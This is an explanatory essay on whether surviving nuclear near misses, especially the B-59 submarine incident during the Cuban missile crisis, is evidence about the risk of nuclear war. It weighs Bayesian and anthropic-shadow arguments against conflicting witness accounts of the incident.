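# Nuclear near misses and observation selection effects: what surviving the Cuban missile crisis shows about the risk

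## The question: what does having survived tell us?

The Cuban missile crisis was a thirteen-day confrontation in October 1962 between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. Historians think this first showdown between nuclear powers could have set off a global war, according to USA Today's *Cuban Missile Crisis, a misplaced tape* (2022). On 27 October, with a settlement close, American forces dropped non-lethal charges near B-59, a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. The incident came to light only many years later, according to AFP's *Nuclear belligerence* (2022). The submarine's captain may have come close to firing the torpedo, and many accounts credit the officer Vasily Arkhipov with stopping him. Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, attributed the peaceful end of the whole crisis to "plain dumb luck", as quoted in the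 magazine Nautilus.

An episode like this, which could have led to nuclear war or another catastrophe but did not, is called a near miss or close call. Near misses seem to be useful evidence about how dangerous the nuclear age has been, but it is unclear what, if anything, we can learn from the crisis having ended well. Suppose the torpedo had led to a general nuclear war (a large exchange between the superpowers, rather than the use of one or a few weapons) that killed everyone. Nobody would now be asking how dangerous 1962 was. Everyone who ever asks would therefore live in a history where the crisis ended well, whether the chance of that was 99% or 1%.

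### Three answers

People have given three answers that seem incompatible. One is that survival shows the danger was smaller than feared. In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong argues that surviving the Cold War is obviously evidence that it was less dangerous. People were by definition more likely to survive a safe Cold War, so learning that they survived must raise the probability that it was safe. The increase may be small, and the Cold War may still have been very dangerous. Armstrong admits he missed this until a few months before writing, and five of the seven people he asked at or around an effective altruism conference also got it wrong.

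Others hold that survival shows nothing about the risk, because nobody could have observed anything else. The blog post *We live in the luckiest timeline* reproduces long lists of nuclear close calls and laboratory accidents and concludes that they give "basically zero insight" into the probability of a catastrophe that would have ended humanity. The world would look the same to survivors whether their chance of surviving had been one in a hundred or one in a trillion. The cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom make a similar point in a paper on cosmic disasters, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, where they note that any observer must find that their own species has survived so far.

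The remaining answer, and the gloomiest, is that survival hides a danger that was larger than the record suggests. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, lists the missile crisis and the submarine among the close calls and concludes that existing estimates of the risk of nuclear war, already unsettling, may be too low. Survivors look back on histories with few disasters in them, and the deadlier a kind of disaster is, the fewer people survive to report it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, modelled this effect for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

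These answers measure danger against different baselines. Armstrong compares what a person should believe after surviving with what that person believed before. Sandberg compares the true risk with the risk a survivor would infer from the historical record. A crisis could conceivably have been less dangerous than people feared at the time but more dangerous than a count of past disasters would suggest, so an argument for one claim does not necessarily count against the other.

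### Bayes's rule, with two coins

Most of the dispute is about how to apply one piece of mathematics. For example, a drawer holds two coins, one fair and one that lands heads nine times in ten. Someone takes out a coin without looking, flips it, and gets heads. Which coin is it?

Before the flip each coin had probability 1/2. That is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is how probable a hypothesis makes the evidence that actually turned up: 0.9 for the biased coin, 0.5 for the fair one. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.45 for the biased coin and 0.25 for the fair one. Those do not add up to 1, so divide each by their sum, 0.70. The result is the posterior, the probability after the evidence: 0.64 for the biased coin. A second head takes it to 0.76. As a formula, with A for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and the bar meaning "given",

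Pr(A | E) = Pr(E | A) × Pr(A) / Pr(E).

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, states the rule that evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it. The prior still matters. If the drawer had held ten coins with only one biased, the same head would have raised the probability that the coin was biased from 10% to 17%, and the coin would probably be fair.

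Armstrong thinks that people who deny that survival is evidence have confused two conditional probabilities. The first is the probability that humanity survived, given that someone is having this conversation, which is 1 however dangerous the Cold War was. The original question was about the second, the probability that the Cold War was dangerous, given that humanity survived.

### Survivors, nets and observers

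Suspicion of evidence from survivors comes from a real error, survivorship bias, which is treating those who came through a process as typical of all who entered it. Thomas gives the example of a researcher, David, who seeks out ten people aged a hundred who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, since David went looking for centenarians and would presumably have found some even if the diet were bad for the heart. Suppose instead that David picks ten young people at random from those who follow the diet, and all ten reach a hundred. Their survival is now good evidence for the diet. David ends up with ten healthy centenarians in both cases, but only in the first did he choose them because they had survived.

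Bostrom (2002) opens *Anthropic Bias* with a similar case from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If the net cannot hold smaller fish, the catch is not evidence that the pond has none. With that net, a catch of only large fish is equally likely whether or not the pond is full of small ones, so by Bayes's rule it does not change the probability of either.

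Bostrom studies observation selection effects, which are distortions in evidence that arise because only some outcomes leave anyone able to observe them. If we asked every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life had evolved on its planet, all of them would say yes, so the poll would not tell us how easily such life evolves. Bostrom adds a proviso that matters a great deal for nuclear war. The poll is useless only if intelligent life would have evolved somewhere whether it evolves easily or rarely. If a theory implies that intelligent life would probably have evolved nowhere, the existence of even one intelligent species is evidence against that theory.

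Thomas gives another reason for caution about the fishing net. Suppose its maker knew the pond and designed the net to catch every fish there. Then the six-inch holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. The angler has learned something even though she could not have caught a small fish. So "I could not have observed anything else" does not settle the question by itself, and one also has to ask how the observer got that net.

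### The firing squad

The best-known argument that "I could not have observed my own death" is not enough to explain survival comes from the philosopher John Leslie's book *Universes* (1989). In his example, a prisoner faces a firing squad, all the marksmen fire, and the prisoner is still alive. Leslie argues that the prisoner should still wonder whether they meant to miss.

Some invented numbers show why the example is persuasive. Suppose there are ten marksmen, each of whom misses by accident one time in ten, and the prisoner thought beforehand that there was a one-in-a-million chance they had agreed to miss. If they aimed to kill, the chance that all ten missed is one in ten billion. If they had agreed to miss, survival was certain. By Bayes's rule, the prisoner who survives should put the odds at about 10,000 to 1 that they missed on purpose.

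The philosopher Elliott Sober has defended a principle that blocks this inference. He was writing about whether the life-friendly constants of physics are evidence for a designer, and he argued that anyone weighing such evidence must take their own existence into account from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* describes the exchange. By the same reasoning, the prisoner's survival has probability 1 whatever the marksmen intended, because the prisoner is alive to think about it. The two likelihoods are then equal, and the prisoner should still put the chance of a plot at one in a million. Leslie, Jonathan Weisberg and Matthew Kotzen all find this very implausible, and they seem right about the prisoner.

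It is harder to say exactly where Sober goes wrong. Weisberg thinks Sober includes too much in the background information. The selection effect is only the conditional "if I am observing anything afterwards, I survived", which is true but leaves open whether the prisoner survives, so survival can still count as evidence. Kotzen would treat facts about how the observation came about as part of the evidence. Sober has replied to his critics, and philosophers still disagree. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* is a recent argument that the objection from observation bias fails.

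The same disagreement appears in the comments under Armstrong's post. One commenter distinguishes the chance that a person living before the Cold War would survive it from the chance that a person living afterwards will find that they survived. The second chance is 1, and nobody learns anything from an event that was certain. The commenter sides with Armstrong because someone who already knows they survived cannot sensibly update on it again.

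The prisoner also has an advantage that most people now alive lack, which is having judged the chances beforehand. An adult in October 1962 was in much the same position, but someone born in 1990 has to imagine what they would have thought without knowing how the crisis ended. Whether this difference matters depends on how one reasons about being one observer among many possible ones, and the two main rules for doing so, the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, can disagree.

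Even if survival counts as evidence, it is far weaker evidence in the nuclear case than in the prisoner's. A crisis with a one-in-four chance of becoming a war ends peacefully 75% of the time, and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance does so 99% of the time. These likelihoods differ by a factor of 1.32, compared with ten billion in the prisoner's case.

How much survival should change someone's estimate of the risk also depends on how sure they were of that estimate. The blogger Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines a dinner at which each guest must pull the trigger of a revolver pointed at their own head. A guest who knows only that the revolver is either full or empty learns from one harmless click that it is empty. A guest who knows that every revolver has bullets in exactly half its chambers learns nothing about the next pull. Dynomight thinks the possibility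 of death is a distraction here, since guests would face the same problem if they fired into the ground and went home after a bang. Someone's best guess in 1962 might have been a 1% chance of nuclear war per year. If they were very unsure of that figure, 62 years without one would lower it to about 0.64%. If they were nearly certain, it would fall only to 0.986%.

### What the numbers are numbers of

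Dynomight gets that 1% by multiplying an assumed 4% chance each year of a crisis as severe as the Cuban one by an assumed 25% chance that such a crisis becomes a nuclear war. A 20% chance of a crisis and a 5% chance of escalation would also give 1%, but we would then expect about twelve crises in 62 years instead of two or three. Historians can count crises, but the count doesn't show how likely a given crisis was to become a nuclear war.

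Many published figures combine how often crises happen with how dangerous each one is. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, wrote in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) that before the war in Ukraine the world was playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years. With a six-chambered revolver, that is a risk of about 1.1% a year, which could result from frequent mild crises or rare severe ones.

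A third quantity is the chance that a nuclear war would leave no observers. The argument that survival is no evidence about the risk holds only if this chance is high. It depends on fallout, harvests and recovery, and has little to do with why crises start or escalate.

The symbols below distinguish these. P and Q come from Milan Ćirković, who used them in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) and again with Sandberg and Bostrom. In his own notes, Sandberg uses Q for the opposite, the chance that a disaster leaves a planet uninhabitable.

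| Symbol | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| P | chance that a dangerous event, such as a nuclear crisis, occurs in a given period | 4% a year |
| Q | chance that observers come through such an event | 75%, if w is 25% and a war kills everyone |
| w | chance that a given nuclear crisis becomes a general nuclear war | 25% |
| W | chance of at least one general nuclear war over the whole Cold War | 36%, at those rates over 45 years |
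| r | number of later observers after a general nuclear war, as a fraction of the number without it | 0 if nobody survives, 1 if the war makes no difference to numbers |

If a general nuclear war kills everyone, then Q for a single crisis is 1 − w. For the whole Cold War, if every year carries the same independent risk, W = 1 − (1 − P × w)^T, where T is the number of years. An annual risk of 1%, for example, becomes a risk of more than one in three over forty-five years.

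We need r because a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. In *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), a blog post about mutually assured destruction, Jeff Kaufman imagines a demon that kills everybody whenever a coin lands tails, so that anyone who sees the coin sees heads. He points out that a war between the superpowers, by contrast, would have left many people alive. People looking back on the Cold War therefore over-sample the peaceful outcome only by the ratio of today's population to the population after a war, which is 1/r. Guesses at r differ widely, partly because people disagree about whom to count. A commenter on *We live in the luckiest timeline* argues that no nuclear incident would have killed more than a quarter of humanity, which makes r about 0.75 if everyone alive counts, and the over-sampling about a third. A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* guesses that after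 a war with a billion deaths, a tenth as many people would be interested in questions like this one. If only those people count as observers, r is about 0.1 and the over-sampling is about tenfold.

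## What happened aboard the submarine B-59

What happened aboard B-59 matters to any estimate of how close the Cuban missile crisis came to war, but it is hard to establish. American records show where the submarine was and when it surfaced. Almost everything known about events inside comes from a few retired Soviet officers, who began to talk about them more than thirty years later. Most of them said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, called for his nuclear torpedo on the evening of 27 October 1962. They disagreed about where he was at the time and why the torpedo was not fired.

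### The hunt

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet submarines, B-4, B-36, B-59 and B-130, left the Kola Peninsula, in the Russian Arctic, for the Cuban port of Mariel, where the Soviet navy planned to set up a base. They were diesel boats of the class NATO called Foxtrot. Each had 22 torpedoes, one with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent 2003), these were among the first Soviet submarines to take nuclear warheads on an operation, and a special officer travelled with each nuclear torpedo.

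A Foxtrot ran on batteries under water. Its diesel engines recharged them but needed air, so it had to surface or raise a breathing tube to run them. Hunters could therefore force a Foxtrot to surface without hitting it, by preventing it from recharging until its batteries ran out.

On 22 October President Kennedy announced that the US Navy would stop ships bringing offensive weapons to Cuba, starting on the 24th. He called this a quarantine because a blockade counted as an act of war. There was no agreed way to tell a submerged submarine to identify itself, so the navy devised one. Its ships would drop four or five practice depth charges, each about the size of a hand grenade, to signal that the submarine should surface heading east.

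Washington sent this procedure to Moscow, but it is unclear whether it reached the submarines. Drent accepts a report that Moscow relayed it to them by radio on 25 October. The Soviet commanders said in interviews that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute at George Washington University that has published most of the documents on the episode. If Savitsky knew the signal, he had less reason to take the explosions for an attack.

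*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) explains that the Americans had orders not to attack the submarines, and that nobody on their side knew about the nuclear torpedoes. The crews were suffering even before the hunt intensified. Their boats' cooling systems suited northern seas, and in the Sargasso Sea the temperature reached about 50°C in the compartments and 60°C or more near the engines. Moscow broadcast to its submarines at a fixed hour, 4 p.m. in the western Atlantic, so a boat had to come near the surface in daylight to listen. The officers followed the crisis mostly through American public radio.

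A patrol aircraft spotted B-59 at dusk on 25 October, about 350 miles south-west of Bermuda. Early on the 27th a plane from the aircraft carrier *Randolph* found it again. Helicopters with sonar joined the search that afternoon, followed by three destroyers. The aircraft and destroyers all dropped signalling charges. B-59 had dived with its batteries nearly flat. Gary Slaughter, then a 23-year-old ensign on the destroyer *Cony*, recalls in Task & Purpose's *A Soviet Nuclear Torpedo, An American Destroyer, And The Cuban Missile Crisis* that his ship made sonar contact at 5 p.m. and that the submarine surfaced at 9 p.m. When *Cony* asked the submarine by signal lamp what ship it was, the Soviet signaller answered "Korabl X" (ship X).

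The evidence for this outline is good. Historians have the destroyers' deck logs, the navy's cables and a December 1962 report by the *Randolph* group, which describes a helicopter's sonar picking up the sound of slamming hatches just after the charges went off. But the men who kept these records didn't know about the torpedo, so the records contain no evidence of what Savitsky said or ordered.

### What the Soviet officers remembered

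The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi first published the story in 1995, in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*. His source was Vadim Orlov, who headed B-59's radio-intercept group in 1962, when he was 25 and on his first long submarine patrol. Mozgovoi printed a longer version of Orlov's account in a 2002 book, and the National Security Archive provides an English translation of that passage, titled *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*.

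In Orlov's account, everything happened under water. The charges exploded right beside the hull, which he compared to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hits it with a sledgehammer. Only the emergency lights worked, and the duty officers began to faint one after another. After about four hours the Americans dropped something stronger, and the crew thought they were finished. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready for battle. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted, and then, "We will die, but we will sink them all". But Orlov said Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath", consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

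The stronger explosion may have come from hand grenades. John Peterson, who had been a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, told a conference in Havana in 2002 that his crew resented their orders to use only practice charges. He said they stuffed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which kept the grenades from going off until they had sunk a couple of hundred metres. Drent suggests instead that the destroyers' charges exploded closer to the submarine than those from the aircraft because the destroyers were directly overhead.

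Orlov described an order to prepare the torpedo, not to fire it. He told the Archive's Svetlana Savranskaya in 2002 that he thought the greater danger had been an accident, with exhausted men handling failing machinery. Burr and Blanton reported that year that the commanders of the other submarines did not think Savitsky would have given even that order. By then Savitsky was dead, and the only public evidence for his outburst was the account of Orlov, who had been a junior officer.

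Arkhipov had already given his own version on 14 October 1997, ten months before he died, at a Moscow conference for the 35th anniversary of the crisis. He had been chief of staff of the four submarines' brigade and had travelled on B-59. The talk is available in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He began by attacking Mozgovoi's article, which he considered part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. The word "nuclear" appears in the talk only where he gives the article's headline.

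Arkhipov said that after B-59 surfaced, planes flew over the conning tower at a height of 20 or 30 metres, destroyers cut across the submarine's path, and aircraft fired more than 300 shells. He then asked why the submarine had not used its weapons. Its instructions allowed conventional weapons on the orders of the navy's commander-in-chief or in case of an armed attack, so without those orders it could use them only if the firing counted as an attack. Arkhipov said a commander might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the boat or past it.

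According to Arkhipov, this did not happen, because a searchlight had blinded the men on the bridge seconds before the firing began and Savitsky "physically could not give any orders". By the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past them. Arkhipov did not mention doing anything himself.

The National Security Archive (2022) published this talk in English for the crisis's sixtieth anniversary and concluded that it implicitly confirms that the captain could have used the nuclear torpedo. The talk supports little more than that. Arkhipov did say that the submarines had been the Soviet forces closest to using their weapons, and it would be odd to describe a hypothetical dive in such detail if there had never been any prospect of one. But he also gave a reason why no order was possible, and he had an obvious motive to protect the navy's reputation, so the talk can be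 read either way.

Ryurik Ketov told the story differently again. He commanded another submarine, B-4, that night, so he must have heard about it afterwards. In an interview with Savranskaya on 12 July 2012, he said that Savitsky, up on the conning tower, believed the war had started. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for torpedo number one, which had the nuclear warhead, to be prepared. He then tried to go below, but the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

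Two more men from B-59 left recollections: Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded one of its torpedo units, and Viktor Mikhailov, its navigator. The historian Serhii Plokhy used both accounts in his book *Nuclear Folly*. According to a summary of Plokhy's account in Peace News, both men say that Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared, then changed his mind and agreed to surface. The Archive says both also support the story of an emergency dive and a call for the torpedo after the boat had surfaced, though neither man was on the conning tower.

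| Witness | Where he was | When he spoke | When the danger arose | What became of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | aboard B-59 | 1995 and 2002 | under water, amid the charges | Savitsky gave it to the torpedo officer, then calmed down |
| Arkhipov | on B-59's conning tower | 1997 | after surfacing, under searchlights | Savitsky could not give one |
| Ketov | aboard B-4 | 2012 | after surfacing | it never reached the torpedo officer; Arkhipov calmed Savitsky |
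| Leonenko and Mikhailov | aboard B-59, below the tower | in later recollections | before surfacing and again after it | Savitsky changed his mind before surfacing |

The known Soviet reports from the end of 1962 do not settle what happened aboard B-59. The Northern Fleet's headquarters wrote one, which describes the atrocious conditions aboard the submarines. The submarine commanders drafted another that December, before they briefed the political and military leadership in Moscow. The Archive thinks Arkhipov probably wrote this draft, which Ketov gave to Savranskaya in July 2012. In it, the commanders complained about American forces a hundred times stronger than their own and even claimed that a torpedo had narrowly missed B-36, but they did not mention any incident aboard B-59.

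The Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret. They had reason to. After they returned, one admiral reportedly told them that it would have been better if they had gone down with their ship, and an officer who had called for a nuclear torpedo without permission could have expected worse. But they would also have left the incident out if it had never happened, so the omission barely changes the odds that it did.

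### Can the accounts be reconciled?

The accounts are easiest to reconcile if Savitsky lost his composure twice, once under water and once on the bridge, as Leonenko's and Mikhailov's recollections suggest. Orlov could then be roughly right that Savitsky regained control of himself the first time, and Ketov that Arkhipov stopped him the second time. Some discrepancies would remain. In Arkhipov's account the blinded captain gives no order, while in Ketov's he gives two. It is also a little surprising that Ketov does not mention the earlier call for the torpedo, if there was one.

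The timing is also uncertain. In the historian Martin Sherwin's version, on a George Mason University page, Savitsky ordered the torpedo loaded at 5 p.m., when *Cony* first made contact by Slaughter's account. Orlov put the outburst after about four hours of explosions, shortly before the submarine surfaced. Plokhy's short retelling in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think* puts the alarm after the surfacing and an exchange of searchlight signals.

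The claim that aircraft fired on B-59 may be a misunderstanding. Mozgovoi's sources told him that Trackers, the *Randolph*'s planes, had strafed the submarine's wake with machine guns. Drent does not believe it, because Trackers carried no machine guns and the pilots did not report any firing, although they described passes with bright lights. Slaughter remembers a Neptune, a much larger land-based patrol plane, dropping several incendiary devices to light its photographs. The flashes were blinding, and men who had just climbed out of a dark, airless submarine could easily have mistaken them for gunfire. Drent's objection applies only to the Trackers, though, and Arkhipov counted four Neptunes, so real shooting is improbable but not impossible.

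Slaughter also remembers that Savitsky then turned the submarine until its forward torpedo tubes pointed at *Cony*. He recalls that the destroyer's captain told him to apologise by signal lamp for the plane's behaviour, and that Savitsky accepted, closed the torpedo-tube doors and went back to his course. This American account fits quite well with Ketov's, in which the scare also ends in an exchange of signals.

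I would trust it more if the rest of the memoir were tidier.

Slaughter learned about the nuclear torpedo only decades later, from the retired American officer Peter Huchthausen. He calls the captain Vitali and says that *Cony* sent bread and cigarettes to the submarine. Drent thinks the gift is "almost certainly apocryphal", since there is no record of it in *Cony*'s log.

### The three-officer vote

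Orlov, Arkhipov and Ketov did not describe a vote on whether to fire B-59's nuclear torpedo. In the best-known version of the story, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire it, and Savitsky and Maslennikov said yes but Arkhipov said no. That version may have grown from Orlov's account, in which the same three men talked before the boat surfaced. But Orlov said Savitsky had already calmed down when he consulted the other two, and nobody refused anything.

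Later writers disagree about what sort of agreement it was. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, described a private agreement among the three officers, who were supposed to check with Moscow first. *Vasily Arkhipov* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article, instead describes a formal rule under which most submarines with nuclear torpedoes needed the consent of the captain and the political officer, while B-59 needed a third signature because Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff. One of the references it cites for the third signature is the Archive's 2022 posting, which confirms Arkhipov's position but doesn't mention signatures. For the claim that only Arkhipov opposed the launch, the article cites Noam Chomsky's *Hegemony or Survival* (2004), a work of political argument by someone with no special access to the witnesses. Plokhy, who had the fuller set of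 recollections, does not confirm the vote, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

The best support for part of the story comes from Savranskaya, who had interviewed both Orlov and Ketov. She said in 2022 that two other officers would have had to confirm an order from Savitsky before anyone could launch the torpedo. If she is right, Savitsky could not have fired alone, but that does not show that the three men ever voted.

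Other evidence about the rules is mixed. Mozgovoi wrote that the submarines could use nuclear weapons only on a special order from the minister of defence. According to the Archive's 2012 posting, the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Huchthausen's *October Fury* has a similar version, but Drent finds it less credible than Mozgovoi's. Huchthausen puts the oral instructions into imagined dialogue, and later in the book a commander opens his sealed orders and reads rules that match Mozgovoi's.

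Huchthausen also writes that the captain of B-130, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The special officer warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters, and then fainted. Shumkov told his subordinates that he had no intention of firing it, "because we would go up with it if we did". If this is accurate, a captain could order the weapon prepared partly for show, and he needed the cooperation of at least one more man aboard. Nobody has recorded what the special officer on B-59 thought.

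### Historians since 2022

For about twenty years after the Havana conference, the debate was mostly about how dangerous the episode had been. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded from interviews and Russian publications that poor communications and failing equipment might have led the commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. More recent work has returned to the question of whether the witnesses are reliable at all.

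Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compared nine published accounts of the confrontation and found many contradictions. He concluded that no participant deserves the title "the man who saved the world", which Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, had given Arkhipov in 2002. He also does not think luck explains the peaceful ending, but Plokhy, who used much of the same testimony, thinks the world escaped by "sheer luck".

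The historian Sergey Radchenko is sceptical for a different reason. In an interview with Meduza, *Closer now than ever* (2024), he said he had hoped to find something about Arkhipov in the files on the crisis that the Russian defence ministry declassified in 2022, but found nothing. He added that this proves nothing, since a report from the submarine may still exist. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2025), he calls the evidence "contradictory oral history" and thinks the danger was much smaller than dramatic accounts suggest.

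The evidence is all oral history or memoir, but there is more of it than the single piece that Savranskaya unearthed. Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov, who were all aboard, say that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo. Ketov, another submarine's commander, said so too, although the commanders had spent almost forty years trying to suppress the story and he had little to gain by telling it about a dead colleague. The four accounts are not independent, since Orlov's had been in print for years before the others became known and could have influenced the other men's memories. Still, it seems more likely than not that Savitsky gave some order to ready the torpedo. The evidence that he came close to firing it, or that Arkhipov was the only obstacle, is much weaker.

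### What is well attested, disputed and unknown

Well attested, from American records or from witnesses who agree:

- Each of the four Foxtrots carried a nuclear torpedo, and the Americans hunting them did not know it.
- American aircraft and destroyers dropped signalling charges on B-59 on 27 October 1962, and it surfaced that evening with its batteries nearly empty and its crew close to collapse.
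- Aircraft then flew low over it with dazzling lights.
- B-59 fired nothing, and slipped away from its escort on 29 October.

Disputed:

- whether Savitsky called for the torpedo under water, on the bridge, or both
- whether the order reached the officer in charge of the torpedo
- whether Savitsky calmed himself or Arkhipov calmed him
- whether any aircraft fired its guns
- whether the submarine had received the American surfacing procedure
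- who had to approve the use of the torpedo, and whether Moscow had to

Unknown:

- how far anyone got in preparing the torpedo, and whether the special officer would have armed it without an order from Moscow
- what Savitsky would have done if nobody had been there to talk to him
- whether a Soviet report on the incident survives in files on Operation Kama, the submarines' mission, which Russia has not declassified
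- how Washington would have answered a nuclear torpedo. A retired American rear admiral told Burr that the response would have been nuclear, and the American carriers had nuclear depth charges on board, but the decision never came up.

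## The argument that survival hides the danger

However close B-59 came to firing, no nuclear war followed. The most pessimistic view is that this peaceful ending hides the danger. The reasoning comes from a model of natural hazards that Ćirković and colleagues published in *Risk Analysis* and that other writers later applied to the Cold War.

### One catastrophe

The model concerns a single catastrophe that may have happened in some stretch of the past. It happens with probability P, and if it does, humanity comes through with probability Q. That leaves three possible histories:

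- no catastrophe, with probability 1 − P
- a catastrophe that people survive, with probability P × Q
- a catastrophe that ends humanity, with probability P × (1 − Q)

Nobody is alive today if humanity ended. The two remaining histories have a combined probability of 1 − P + PQ, so by Bayes's rule the chance that the catastrophe lies in the past of someone who exists now is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The paper's example is an eruption like that of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago and may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people. Suppose there is an even chance of such an eruption in a million years (P = 0.5), and humanity has one chance in ten of surviving it (Q = 0.1). Now imagine a thousand Earths. There is no eruption on 500 of them. The other 500 have one, and people survive on 50 of those. Observers therefore live on 550 Earths, and only 50 of these,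 or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the true chance by the chance among survivors and call the result the overconfidence parameter, η:

η = P ÷ [PQ / (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

In the Toba example this is 0.55 / 0.1, or 5.5. No single observer finds an eruption rate of 1 in 11, because each Earth has either had its eruption or not. Sandberg imagines observers from many planets pooling their fossil records, which together would show that rate.

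The factor depends mainly on how deadly the catastrophe is. It is also somewhat larger for rare catastrophes than for common ones:

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | η when P = 0.5 | η when P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 500.5 | 990 |

As Q shrinks, the numerator approaches 1 − P and the denominator approaches zero, so η grows without limit. Among the thousand Earths, fewer and fewer of the 500 with an eruption still have anyone alive, while the 500 without one all keep their observers. When Q reaches zero, every surviving observer finds no eruption in the record, whatever P was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to wipe us out, we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

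They use this conclusion against a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe. Some physicists had worried that a collider might trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything in its path. Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered in 1983 that cosmic rays hit the Earth and the Moon with far more energy than any collider could produce, and that both were still here after about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom object that if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it.

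They think we can still learn about such risks. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a black hole will hit the Earth from what they know about nearby stars, because that evidence doesn't come from the Earth's own history. Tegmark and Bostrom had already used the ages of planets to get around the problem, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall later tried to correct for it in estimates of the natural extinction rate.

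### Many catastrophes and an empty corner

A longer history can contain several disasters. Divide it into N periods, each with the same chance P of a disaster and the same chance Q that observers come through it. The probability that observers exist at the end and find exactly k disasters behind them is

C(N, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(N − k) × Q^k,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k disasters among N periods. Without the last term, this would be the ordinary formula for getting k heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The last term is there because observers must survive every one of the k disasters, and it penalises eventful histories.

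With four periods and the Toba numbers, observers remain on only about 9% of Earths. Of those Earths, 68% had no eruption, compared with 6% of all Earths. The survivors find 0.36 eruptions on average, while the average across all Earths is two, which is again 5.5 times as many.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom also work in the other direction, inferring how deadly disasters are from the number in the record. They start by treating every combination of frequency and deadliness as equally likely. A record with no disasters gives no information about how deadly they are. Each disaster that people have survived makes high deadliness less plausible. After two, the expected value of Q, the chance of surviving a disaster, rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

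*Anthropic Shadow* takes its title from the empty corner of a chart that plots past catastrophes by date and severity. A mild event can appear anywhere on the chart, but a very severe one can appear only if it happened long ago, because life needs tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction. The corner for severe and recent events must therefore be empty on any chart that anyone is around to draw. It represents the past catastrophes we could not observe because they would have prevented our existence. People now also use "anthropic shadow" for the claim that we underestimate risk as a result.

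"Anthropic Shadow" illustrates the effect with a plot of the sizes and ages of known impact craters on Earth. The corner for large, recent craters is nearly empty. The one clear exception is the Chicxulub crater, from the impact 65 million years ago at the end of the age of the dinosaurs. The paper points out that we could never have found traces of an asteroid 100 kilometres across that had hit within the last million years, so their absence doesn't show that such impacts are vanishingly unlikely.

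But the corner would also be nearly empty if giant impacts were very rare, and the chart alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. The Moon's craters could help, since an impact there would not have stopped anyone from evolving here. In 2010, however, nobody could date enough of them, and most of the large ones come from an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago.

### From volcanoes to the Cold War

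Ćirković and colleagues wrote mostly about natural hazards. They expect the bias to matter for events that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, whose probability is quite uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from records on Earth. Their examples are impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares. They mention nuclear war only as an example of a human-made threat to humanity's existence, and never apply the model to it. They say the statistics of deep history generally reveal little about human-made hazards, except for collider accidents, because the same kinds of collisions may occur in nature.

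Others have made this argument, often informally. In *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, Kaufman describes people using it against the claim that mutually assured destruction had worked. They said nobody could have looked back on a failure, so the peaceful ending doesn't tell us how well deterrence worked. Kaufman also notes that the selection can be partial. If the demon in his coin example killed everyone after only 40% of tails, survivors would see a fair coin land heads 62.5% of the time.

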